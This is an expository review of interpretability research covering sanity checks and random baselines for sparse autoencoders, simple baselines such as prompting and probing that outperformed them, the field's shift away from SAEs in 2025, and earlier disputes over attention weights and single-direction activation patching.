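An SAE has an encoder, which decides how active each feature is, and a decoder, which holds the direction that each feature adds to the reconstruction. Training normally adjusts both. Korznikov and colleagues built three baselines that restrict this:

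- The *frozen decoder* keeps its random initial directions, and only the encoder learns.
- The *frozen encoder* keeps its random initial weights, so the SAE can learn only the decoder and the threshold at which each feature becomes active.
- The *soft-frozen decoder* may adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point (1 would mean no change in direction).

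They trained these and ordinary SAEs on two language models, mainly Google's Gemma-2-2B, and compared them on standard metrics. Interpretability measures how accurately a language model, given a feature's explanation, predicts whether a text activates that feature. For sparse probing, researchers pick the single feature that best separates texts with a concept, such as positive sentiment, from texts without it, and train a probe on that feature alone. Causal editing tests whether changing a few features can, for example, make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there.

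Korznikov and colleagues report that their baselines match trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The baseline scores for interpretability and causal editing come from the soft-frozen decoder, but the one for sparse probing comes from the frozen decoder. The table gives the results for one SAE design, BatchTopK, at layer 12 of Gemma. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reconstructs.

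| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder, similarity ≥ 0.8 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Soft-frozen decoder, similarity ≥ 0.9 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| Soft-frozen decoder, similarity ≥ 0.95 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| Frozen decoder, uniformly random directions | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| Frozen decoder, directions drawn to resemble activations | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
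| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

No single baseline matches the trained SAE on everything. The frozen decoder comes close on sparse probing but is far behind on causal editing, and the soft-frozen decoder does the reverse. The trained SAE was significantly better than the baseline in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 in sparse probing and 20 of 30 in causal editing. These comparisons covered both language models and two SAE designs, with three training runs each. "Match" is therefore too strong a word for many of these results. With only three runs, the lack of a significant difference is also weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good.

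The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that starting point. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 leaves a lot of room for learning. When Korznikov and colleagues tighten the limit, the causal editing score falls from 0.728 to 0.681, though they describe the downstream scores as largely stable. The causal editing score drops further, to 0.562, when the directions are completely frozen. The small declines could be noise, but the last drop is larger than the variation between runs, so this metric does seem to respond to what the decoder learns.

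The results for sparse probing are more damaging. Completely frozen directions score at least as well as soft-frozen ones and come within a few points of learned ones. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that, for almost any concept, some of the 73,728 features will track it by chance. At the later layer 19, however, the trained SAE beats the best baseline by about five points with one design and eight with the other.

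Another reason some of the ties in causal editing are uninformative is that neither the trained SAEs nor the baselines could edit facts effectively. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would get 0 and 1, or 0.5 overall. At layer 19, the trained SAEs scored 0.51 and the baselines between 0.49 and 0.51, so the tie there is little evidence of what either had learned.

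### Whether a tie counts against the method or the metric

If a metric gives trained and random versions the same score, that score should not change anyone's opinion about whether an SAE has learned meaningful features. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

odds after seeing the score = odds before × *P*(score | meaningful features) / *P*(score | no meaningful features)

A tie means the fraction is close to 1, so the odds barely change. The score is then no longer a reason to trust SAEs, but any other good reasons still stand. Korznikov and colleagues similarly call their findings a critique of evaluation and "not a verdict against SAEs".

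The saliency test could support a harsher conclusion because it compared the explanations themselves. When guided backpropagation produced the same map for a trained and a random network, the map could not contain information about what training had changed. Heap and colleagues compared scores, which can be the same for two very different sets of features.

Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs more directly, on artificial data whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each data point from about 20 of them. They then trained four SAE designs with 3,200 features each and looked for the true directions among the learned ones. When all features were equally common, the TopK design recovered 99.9% of them. The other three recovered almost none (BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200), although they explained about 67% of the variance. When some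 features were much more common than others, as in real language models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

This result counts against the three designs because they achieved good reconstruction with the wrong features. How far it applies to real language models is less certain. The artificial problem is harder in one respect, because random directions overlap more in 100 dimensions than in 2,304. But real features are often correlated with one another, which Korznikov and colleagues expect to make recovery even harder.

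They also found that frozen versions of TopK came close to the trained version on Gemma, and concluded that TopK's success had been an artefact of the artificial setup. Their own results undermine this conclusion, because if the metrics don't reveal whether an SAE has found the right features, they can't show that TopK failed to find them in Gemma.

### A test against many random networks

Each of these checks compared a trained version with a handful of random ones and left readers to judge whether the difference was large enough. Maxime Méloux and colleagues proposed a formal test in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), whose title refers to a brain-scanning study that found apparent activity in a dead fish. The test has four steps:

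1. Choose a statistic, such as a probe's accuracy or how well a circuit reproduces the network's behaviour.
2. Apply the interpretability method to the trained network and record the statistic.
3. Randomise the network *B* times, applying the same method to each version.
4. Count how many random networks, *k*, do at least as well as the trained one.

The p-value is then

*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1)

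If 3 of 100 random networks do at least as well as the trained one, *p* is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible *p* is 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, so 20 can be enough for a significant result.

Méloux and colleagues ran three probing tasks, comparing against 100 random networks each time. For the first, they averaged BERT's activations over each of 1,000 film-review sentences and trained probes to tell positive sentences from negative ones. Probes on every layer easily beat guessing, but none was significantly better than probes on random networks. A random network still gives each word its own vector, so the average contains information about which words are present, and words like "awful" or "wonderful" may be enough to identify the sentiment. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since probes on its later layers did somewhat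 better than those on random networks, though not significantly. A researcher who compared the probes only with guessing would have credited BERT with much that the words alone can explain.

For part of speech, only BERT's middle layers were significantly better than the random networks. The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small Pythia model. For this task, Méloux and colleagues kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates. Random layers reduced this to 38% by the end of the network, while the trained layers did slightly better. By the last layers, the trained network was about 25 standard deviations above the random ones. A modest improvement can be this many standard deviations when the random networks differ very little from one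 another, so researchers should report both the size of the improvement and the number of standard deviations.

Randomising everything would have changed what the comparison tested, because the spatial information in the embeddings would then have counted as something the network learned. Méloux and colleagues list other possible comparisons, such as partly trained networks or random rotations of the activations, and ask researchers to report which one they used. Their claim that no "dead salmon artifacts" can remain with fully random weights overstates what a p-value can guarantee. At a threshold of 0.05, up to one in twenty tests will give a false positive when there is no real effect, and a researcher who tests a dozen layers has a dozen chances to get one.

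### Explanations that fit equally well

Passing the test would still not show that an explanation is the right one. Méloux and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network. Its input *X* is 0 or 1, two internal units *A* and *B* both copy *X*, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A researcher might switch off *B* and find that *A* alone is a circuit that reproduces the output perfectly, while another might switch off *A* and find the same for *B*. Both circuits get a perfect score, so comparing them with random networks gives no reason to prefer either.

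The two circuits are equally small, so preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, and the researcher needs a different experiment. Forcing *A* to 1 makes the full network output 1 whatever the input. In the circuit with only *B*, the output would still equal *X*, which doesn't match the full network when *X* is 0. Forcing *B* to 1 rules out the circuit with only *A* in the same way, leaving only the circuit that contains both units.

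Statisticians call a question non-identifiable when the evidence cannot single out one answer. Méloux and colleagues argue that this is the deeper problem in interpretability and that most common tasks suffer from it. Until researchers find an experiment that separates the candidate explanations, they should report all of them. In a large model, nobody knows in advance which interventions would separate them. The tiny network proves that the problem can occur, but it was designed to have two identical routes, so it can't show how often the problem occurs. Members of the same team had earlier provided better evidence by searching small networks exhaustively and finding many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour. In Jiang's networks, a property stayed readable after one direction was removed, which suggests that duplicated information is common in trained networks as well.

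### Why each group had to learn the lesson again

The papers' reference lists suggest that the check spread unevenly. Adebayo and colleagues don't cite Conneau and colleagues. Heap and colleagues credit Adebayo and colleagues with the idea but cite none of the work on controls for probes. Korznikov and colleagues cite Heap and colleagues but not Adebayo and colleagues, even though the title *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* closely resembles Adebayo and colleagues' title. The *Dead Salmons* paper later brings these lines of work together. Reference lists don't show what researchers had read, but a newcomer who followed the citations in a recent SAE paper could easily miss the earlier disputes about the check.

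SAE researchers had run this control before. According to Heap and colleagues, Trenton Bricken and others at Anthropic compared trained and random networks in 2023, in one of the papers that made SAEs popular. They used a one-layer transformer, and the automated interpretability scores clearly favoured the trained network. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing networks than from random ones. The field therefore had some reason to think that SAEs had passed. The control had to be repeated because the result changed with model size and perhaps with the kind of data.

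The amount of computation each control needs probably mattered too. Randomising a network and recomputing its saliency maps requires no training. A control task for a probe requires training one more small classifier. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on a high-end processor to train each SAE, and running all three of their baselines quadruples the work.

A further explanation, from Méloux and colleagues, is that researchers tend to treat each failure as a defect of one method and look for a better method, although the remedies they find are often the same statistical ones. The move from probes to SAEs fits this account. A common worry about probes was that they learn the task from their labels. SAEs are trained without labels, so researchers could easily have assumed that the old controls no longer applied. But the automated scores brought back a familiar problem, because a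 feature that only responds to the word "bark" can score highly in a network that has learned nothing.

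## Simple baselines and the change of opinion on sparse autoencoders

A random network or a frozen SAE shows how much of a score depends on training. Another kind of baseline tests whether a simpler method would have worked as well. SAE researchers seldom ran this test before 2025. Between January and March of that year, three teams compared SAEs with prompts, ordinary probes and other simple methods, and the SAEs mostly did worse. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, one of the main developers of SAEs, cut back its work on them. Christopher Potts, who co-wrote the first of the three studies, thinks the evidence mattered less than who presented it.

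### The rise of SAEs

SAEs became popular after October 2023, when Trenton Bricken and others at Anthropic published their work on a one-layer transformer. In May 2024, Anthropic showed that the method also worked on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Its researchers amplified features related to the Golden Gate Bridge to make the model bring up the bridge in its answers, but they did not compare this with prompting the model to mention it.

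*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) lists eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, six of them between late April and the end of July 2024. That summer, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. Training the SAEs took more than a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3.

Developers mostly judged new SAE designs by how accurately they reconstructed activations from a few features. Kantamneni and colleagues found only three studies in which SAEs had helped with a practical task, such as removing bias from a classifier. Each covered a single example, and some used weak baselines. The team also knew of only two negative results. In September 2024, Maheep Chaudhary and Atticus Geiger found that SAE features were worse than single neurons at separating facts about places. A month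 later, Eoin Farrell, Yeu-Tong Lau and Arthur Conmy reported that SAEs were less effective than existing methods at making a model forget knowledge useful for bioweapons.

### Prompts against features

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested whether methods could detect a concept in a text and steer a model towards it. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers across two Gemma models from Neuronpedia, a website with automatically written labels for Gemma Scope features. For each concept, a language model wrote 72 texts that expressed it, and the Gemma model supplied 72 that did not. These examples cost less than a cent per concept.

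In the detection test, each method scored new texts, some of them deliberately difficult. If the concept were the barking of dogs, for example, a difficult text might mention the bark of a tree. In the steering test, the model had to follow an ordinary instruction while working the concept into its answer. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency, and Wu and colleagues combined the ratings:

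overall score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

If any rating is zero, the overall score is zero. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), which later used the same scoring, gives examples. With an "alcohol" feature switched on, a model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised the user to drink responsibly. Its ratings were 2, 2 and 1, and its overall score was 1.5. With a "China" feature switched on, a model asked about sights in Montgomery, Alabama, described Beijing. It got full marks for the concept but zero for the instruction, so its overall score was zero.

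The table gives averages over the four layers. Detection scores are AUROC, where random guessing gives 0.5, and steering scores are the overall score, which has a maximum of 2.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
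| SAE, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Wu and colleagues concluded that SAEs were not competitive on either test, and that steering through activations was still far behind prompting and fine-tuning. The paper's subtitle says that "even simple baselines" outperform SAEs. For steering, this is true of prompting, fine-tuning and the difference between averages, but the linear probe and three other simple or supervised methods did worse than SAEs. The difference between averages also beat the SAE on only 58.7% of concepts, counting ties as half. (The running text has 61.6%, which does not match the results for the four layers.)

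Much of the SAEs' weakness in detection came from their automatic labels. When Wu and colleagues instead chose each feature by how well it separated the training texts, AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, and they acknowledged that the labels were partly to blame for the poor results. But word counts alone scored 0.914, so the test was too easy to show that any of the best methods had detected more than vocabulary. Choosing features by how well they separated the texts did not improve steering, perhaps because a feature that responds to a concept may not make the model talk about it.

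### Adding SAEs to a researcher's tools

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether probes work better on SAE features than on the original activations. They used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page or an athlete played basketball. For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activity differed most between the two answers and trained a linear classifier on them. The baselines were five standard methods applied directly to the activations, including logistic regression, nearest neighbours and an MLP.

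An SAE has many settings, so a researcher who tries enough of them will find one that beats the baselines on some test data by chance. Kantamneni and colleagues guarded against this with what they called a "quiver of arrows". For each task, they picked the method that did best on separate validation data and recorded its test score. They then repeated the selection with SAE probes added to the available methods, and counted the probes as useful only if the test score rose.

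With plenty of data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAEs to help more in difficult conditions, where a classifier limited to a few meaningful features might be less easily misled. They tried small training sets, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test texts that differed from the training texts, but SAEs gave no consistent advantage in any of these conditions. In one failure, the AUROC of a feature that detected the phrase "living room" fell from 0.99 in English to 0.64 after translation into French, because the feature did not activate on the French phrase.

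Kantamneni and colleagues also tried to explain why Anthropic had reported a small advantage for SAE probes in October 2024. Anthropic's probes used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, while theirs had used only the last token. When they copied Anthropic's approach on 60 of their tasks, the share on which SAE probes beat the baseline rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the baseline still used only the last token. When they added a baseline that could also use the whole text, the share fell to 8.7%, so more than half of the apparent wins had come from giving the SAE probes more of the text than the baseline.

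The study began as a two-week project supervised by Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team. Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels first published encouraging results under the title *SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!* They later changed the title and added a note that their results were now "substantially more negative". In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* (2025), they recall being "initially tricked" several times by promising results that disappeared when they built a stronger baseline. They had wanted SAEs to beat the baselines, so their reversal is good evidence that baseline comparisons can change the minds of people who hoped for the opposite result.

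Kantamneni and colleagues ran the comparison at layer 20 because their baselines did best there. A reader objected that some concepts might be easier for an SAE to find at another layer, and the reply was that the choice did somewhat favour ordinary probes. SAEs did better in one case study, which used a well-known grammar dataset where many sentences were mislabelled. On those sentences, a single SAE feature was clearly more accurate than logistic regression.

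### DeepMind's negative results

On 26 March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published results that they thought did not suit a formal paper. They had trained probes to detect whether a user was asking for something harmful. Some of the harmful requests included jailbreaks, wording meant to get around a model's safety training. Some of the harmless ones quoted a harmful request but asked only how many words it contained. The researchers trained the probes on 4,046 examples and mainly tested them on 3,850 examples from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

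A linear probe on the activations was almost perfect even on the new jailbreaks. A probe that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. A probe that used about 20 features could, but it generalised less well than the linear probe, although Smith and colleagues had expected the reverse. They then trained the SAEs further on conversations, in case the original training data had contained too little chat. This closed about half the gap with the linear probe. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations also did worse than one trained on the activations, so the reconstruction had lost some relevant information.

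SAEs were useful for checking the data. One feature separated harmful from harmless examples by detecting question marks, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. Smith and colleagues removed this difference before running the comparison. They point out that this also helped the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned to rely on question marks and generalised less well.

They decided to give basic SAE research less priority and speculated that the field had over-invested in SAEs. They said their own results would not have been enough to justify this, and cited three other negative results: Wu and colleagues on steering, Kantamneni and colleagues on probing, and Farrell, Lau and Conmy on unlearning.

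### A better result for steering

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen published a partial rebuttal of AxBench, with the subtitle *Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines*. They suspected that SAEs had done badly because researchers had steered with mislabelled features, so they relabelled features using posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions. Their procedure had four steps:

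1. For each post, measure the share of tokens on which a feature is active.
2. Match features to tags, so that a feature active mostly in posts tagged "baseball" gets that label.
3. Discard rare tags and features that seem to have little effect on the model's output.
4. Keep the 50 best matches.

On Gemma-2-9B, features labelled this way steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA result for several forums. Steering with these features brought the intended concept into the answer almost as often as prompting did, which suggests that the new labels were mostly right. Prompting still scored better overall. The method also worked at a layer that Jørgensen and Hansen had not used when tuning it, but they could not steer Llama-3.1-8B well.

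Jørgensen and Hansen changed the concepts as well as the labels, keeping the features that best matched common topics, whereas AxBench drew 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's list. Prompting also scored higher on these common topics, so some of the gain probably came from easier concepts. The "close to LoRA" result is weaker than it sounds, because LoRA was scored on AxBench's original concepts and might also have done better on the new ones.

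Jørgensen and Hansen also chose a separate steering strength for each feature. They write that Wu and colleagues used the same strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues say they chose it separately for each concept. The difference is that Wu and colleagues based each choice on five instructions, while Jørgensen and Hansen used about fifteen at a time from a set of twenty.

For comparison, Jørgensen and Hansen steered with 100 random features under their original Neuronpedia labels and got results similar to AxBench's. This supports AxBench's measurements but narrows its conclusion. A researcher who picks an SAE feature by its automatic label will usually steer badly, but some features work much better when someone has checked what they do.

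### Looking for something nobody has labelled

In a discussion of DeepMind's results, Sam Marks, who worked on the SAE study on removing bias from a classifier, objected that probing was a poor test of SAEs. Marks argued that even an SAE that perfectly decomposed a model's activations might not produce better probes. The data-processing inequality supports this, because an SAE computes its features from the activations, so the features cannot contain information that the activations lack. A probe can also be trained directly on labelled examples of the concept, while an SAE learns its features without information about the task they will be used for.

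SAEs may be more useful when researchers don't know what to look for, since researchers can't label examples of a problem they haven't thought of. Smith and colleagues, for example, would probably not have trained a probe for question marks. One member of the DeepMind team replied to Marks that most of the best uses of SAEs were in discovery and generating hypotheses. Kantamneni and Engels also found SAEs convenient for this, because Neuronpedia already had labels and example texts for each feature.

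Discovery can still have a baseline without labels. Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE feature that distinguished text written by ChatGPT from human text mainly by its punctuation. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human ones in a space. They then ran an ordinary logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it also responded most strongly to punctuation. They add that the probing approach might miss a flaw that was only the second or third strongest signal, which an SAE could show as a separate feature.

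Marks gave two more examples of baselines that had done unexpectedly well. In an exercise where teams looked for a hidden flaw in a model, searching the training data by meaning proved a good alternative to SAEs. In the study on bias, Marks and colleagues had used SAE features to stop a classifier from relying on gender when it guessed people's professions, but deleting gendered words also worked well. Marks accepted that such results should lower expectations, but of interpretability in general rather than of SAEs in particular. Marks valued the bias experiment mainly because it removed a known problem without using labelled data that isolated gender. Because deleting words also worked, the experiment is weaker evidence that SAEs could do this in harder cases.

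### Evidence or standing

In 2026, Christopher Potts of Stanford, an adviser to AxBench's lead authors, wrote in notes to a comic song about the dispute that most negative evaluations of SAEs carried little weight until influential insiders began to criticise SAEs. Attitudes then shifted abruptly, according to Potts. Potts helped develop a rival causal method and has an obvious interest in the idea that AxBench deserved more attention. Potts is open about this, calls one of the song's lines about Anthropic "sour grapes", and includes a verse criticising causal methods.

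The table sets the main events side by side.

| Date | Event | Connection to SAE research |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Potts writes on Twitter that the rush to SAEs seems premature | Outsider |
| September 2024 | Chaudhary and Geiger: neurons beat SAE features | Geiger also co-wrote AxBench |
| October 2024 | Farrell, Lau and Conmy: SAEs are worse at making a model forget | Conmy belongs to DeepMind's team |
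| January 2025 | Wu and colleagues: simple methods beat SAEs | Rivals, with advice from Nanda on choosing features |
| January 2025 | Sharkey and colleagues review open problems, including flaws in SAEs | Authors include Anthropic and DeepMind researchers |
| February 2025 | Kantamneni and colleagues: no consistent gain in probing | Nanda and Rajamanoharan are co-authors |
| 26 March 2025 | Smith and colleagues announce a change of direction | DeepMind's own team |
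| March 2025 | Anthropic publishes work based on transcoders | Anthropic had made SAEs popular |

The studies give Potts's account some support. AxBench covered 500 concepts at each of four layers, and Kantamneni and colleagues covered 113 tasks. Smith and colleagues added one task in an informal post and said that it was not decisive. If researchers had responded only to the amount of new evidence, the first two studies should have changed their opinions more than the third did.

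But the dates don't fit the simple explanation that the field ignored outsiders and then listened to insiders. Conmy helped report a negative result in October 2024, and interest in SAEs remained high, so an insider's name was evidently not enough to change opinion. AxBench appeared only two months before DeepMind's announcement, which left little time to see whether the field would respond to it or ignore it. The announcement cited AxBench as one of its reasons, so outside criticism influenced at least one group of insiders.

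Potts dates SAEs' dominance of the field to roughly 23 May 2024 through 26 March 2025, the day of the DeepMind post. If the period ends with the post by definition, the timing is not evidence that the post ended it. A better test would count the new interpretability papers that used SAEs each month and record researchers' reasons for stopping. Potts instead offers personal observation, including conversations with junior researchers who thought SAEs were the only possible approach.

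An accumulation of problems with SAEs explains DeepMind's decision at least as well as the probing results alone. In the exchange with Marks, a member of the team denied that those results were the only reason for the change of course. They also cited several failed applications, defects in SAEs that had gradually come to light, and the lack of convincing successes. Any one failure could have been bad luck in the choice of task, but four failures on different tasks are harder to explain that way. The fourth may have seemed decisive only because it came last.

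A critic's standing can also be evidence. DeepMind's team had put a lot of work into SAEs and had good reason to want them to succeed. It also knew how to train them well, so readers could not easily blame its failure on inexperience, as they might a rival's. Researchers who trusted its findings more than AxBench's were not necessarily irrational, though they may have given too little weight to the same evidence when it came from outside.

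New methods gave researchers another reason to move on from SAEs. A transcoder is also a sparse model with a large dictionary of features, but it is trained to imitate what a part of the network computes, while an SAE only reconstructs activations. Anthropic moved to transcoders in the same month as DeepMind's announcement, which could have made two separate decisions look like one sudden reversal, but Anthropic was not rejecting the basic idea of sparse feature dictionaries. Smith and colleagues doubted that transcoders would transform the field either.

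Each of these explanations is probably partly right. Several groups had found similar problems, and DeepMind's post brought them together and announced a decision based on them. The team's reputation probably brought the conclusion to more people and made it more convincing. The available record cannot show how much slower the change would have been without it.

### What researchers did differently afterwards

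Drawing on this experience, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) recommended that researchers first try simple methods such as prompting and probing, and design new ones only when those fail. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda reported having become "a big convert to probes". Other researchers who had worked on SAEs drew different conclusions. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, who had led the work on the TopK design for SAEs, defended the goal of fully understanding how networks work, which DeepMind's team had moved away from.

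This was a change in what some people worked on. A change in how the field tests its claims is harder to see, but later papers on SAEs give some sign of one. Korznikov and colleagues cite AxBench and the DeepMind post as reasons to doubt SAEs, and built their frozen baselines partly in response to such doubts. Jørgensen and Hansen set out to defend SAEs, yet they reported the comparison with prompting, which SAEs lost. Potts argues that a shared benchmark gets results considered regardless of who produced them, and AxBench did give both sides a common set of tests. It also made it normal to include a strong competitor in the results, but not to test that competitor on the same task. Jørgensen and Hansen reran only the prompting baseline on their new concepts and took the LoRA score from the earlier study.

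## Published critiques and replies over attention and causal methods

The two sides of the argument over SAEs could at least compare scores on AxBench. In four other disputes, each side designed its own experiments, and researchers disagreed about both the results and what the experiments measured. These disputes were about attention weights, patching along a single direction, scores for circuits, and how small networks learn group multiplication.

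### Attention weights as explanations

Many text classifiers of the 2010s put an attention layer on top of an LSTM. The LSTM turns each word *t* into a vector *hₜ*, and the attention layer gives that vector a weight *αₜ*. The weights add up to 1, and the classifier bases its prediction on the weighted average

*h* = α₁*h*₁ + α₂*h*₂ + …

Researchers often coloured the words of a text by their attention weights and presented the result as the reason for the prediction. If "waste" had the largest weight in a film review classified as negative, readers would naturally conclude that the word had caused the prediction.

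Jain and Wallace (*Attention is not Explanation*, 2019) tested this reading on sentiment analysis, question answering and other tasks, including some that used medical notes. They compared each word's attention weight with its gradient and with how much the prediction changed when they deleted the word. On film reviews, the average rank correlation between attention and gradients was only 0.37. The correlation rose to about 0.65 when they replaced the LSTM with a simple layer that processes each word separately.

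For each text, Jain and Wallace then searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones but changed the predicted probability by at most 0.01. They measured the difference with a divergence that runs from 0 for identical weights to a maximum of 0.69, and the search often came close to that maximum. In one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative ones "was", yet the prediction was the same. Jain and Wallace argued that the two words could not both be responsible, so an attention map that highlights either one is misleading.

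The LSTM probably explains much of this. It reads the whole text in both directions, so the vector for "was" may already contain information about "waste", and the classifier can use either vector. This account also fits an exception in hospital notes, where a few words are nearly decisive evidence of diabetes and changing the weights for patients with diabetes did change the prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but objected to the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the part of the network that computes them and searched for alternatives separately for each text, so perhaps no trained network would produce such weights. An average film review has 179 words, so the search could adjust 179 weights while having to preserve only one output. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that finding a second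 explanation does not make the first false, because attention can provide *an* explanation without providing the only one.

They proposed four tests of their own:

- Train the classifier with equal weights for all words, to see whether it needs attention at all.
- Retrain it with different random seeds, to see how much the weights normally vary.
- Impose the learned weights on a simpler network that sees each word separately, to see whether they help it.
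- Train an "adversary", a complete second network that imitates the original's predictions but uses different weights.

The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1.

| Task | LSTM, learned weights | LSTM, equal weights | Simple network, equal weights | Simple network, LSTM's weights | Simple network, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
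| Type of anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film reviews, sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Film reviews, full | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

Equal weights lowered scores by less than one point on two further tasks, which involved sorting news or forum posts by topic. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped these tasks, which Jain and Wallace had used as evidence, because a classifier that doesn't need attention cannot show whether attention explains anything.

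The adversarial networks support Jain and Wallace more than the reply's title suggests. On full film reviews, one adversarial network's weights diverged from the original's by 0.615, close to the maximum, while its F1 score of 0.905 was as good as the original's. Alternative weights therefore exist even when a single network has to produce them for every text. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that a simple network did worse on film reviews with these weights than with equal weights. This shows that the original weights contain useful information about words. But Jain and Wallace had asked whether the original network's prediction depended on its weights, and a test on another network can't answer that. The weights also come from an LSTM that processes the whole text, so they may give the simple network some of what the LSTM has already computed.

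The rest of the disagreement was over the meaning of "explanation". A faithful explanation identifies what made the network give its answer, while a plausible one only has to make sense to a person. Jain and Wallace wanted faithful explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention may qualify as an explanation under one definition but not the other, and that the existence of adversaries should worry anyone looking for a single faithful explanation.

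The exchange improved the evidence. Wiegreffe and Pinter first published their objections as a blog post, and Jain and Wallace revised their paper in response. Jain and Wallace had also released their code, which made the new tests much easier to run.

Later work mostly treated the dispute as a reason for caution. In *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), Bastings and Filippova asked why anyone who wants faithful word-importance scores should use attention when saliency methods exist for that purpose. Some saliency methods had failed Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test two years earlier. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022), Akula and Zhu tested whether attention maps increase people's trust in a model and their reliance on it, and found that they do not. This test added another standard, because an explanation can increase trust without being accurate. *A General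 Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) cites the dispute to urge extreme care in reading attention patterns, and *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) considers the debate unlikely to end soon.

### Patching along a single direction

Activation patching normally copies a whole activation, but if a network stores a concept along one direction, a researcher may want to copy only that part. With *a* as the activation to copy from, *b* as the one to change and *v* as a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

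*b* + (*v*·*a* − *v*·*b*)*v*

Distributed alignment search (DAS), from Atticus Geiger and colleagues, trains a direction in a network's activations so that patching along it changes the output as if a chosen concept had changed. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can succeed through a pathway the network doesn't normally use.

An activation with only two numbers is enough to see how. Suppose the first number is 1 for one kind of input and −1 for the other, but nothing later in the network reads it. The second number is always 0, but the output would be twice its value if it ever changed. The network therefore outputs 0 for both kinds of input. Copying the whole activation *a* = (1, 0) over *b* = (−1, 0) has no effect on the output. Now take *v* = (1, 1)/√2, which lies halfway between the two axes. The patch gives

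(−1, 0) + √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

and the output jumps to 2. The patch has used the difference in the first number, which Makelov and colleagues call causally disconnected, to switch on the second, which they call dormant. A researcher who saw only the jump might conclude that the network represents the concept along *v*.

Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 Small. The task, known as indirect object identification (IOI), was to complete texts such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". An earlier study by Kevin Wang and colleagues had traced the circuit for this task and found that it depends on which name comes first. The MLP in layer 8 contributed little. Makelov and colleagues trained one DAS direction for name order in that MLP and another in the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output.

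The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference (the right name's logit minus the wrong name's) and how often the model switched to the wrong name. A reduction above 100% means the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

| Location | What the patch copies | Reduction in preference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, layer 8 | Everything | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP, layer 8 | DAS direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
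| MLP, layer 8 | DAS direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream | Everything | 123.6% | 54.8% |
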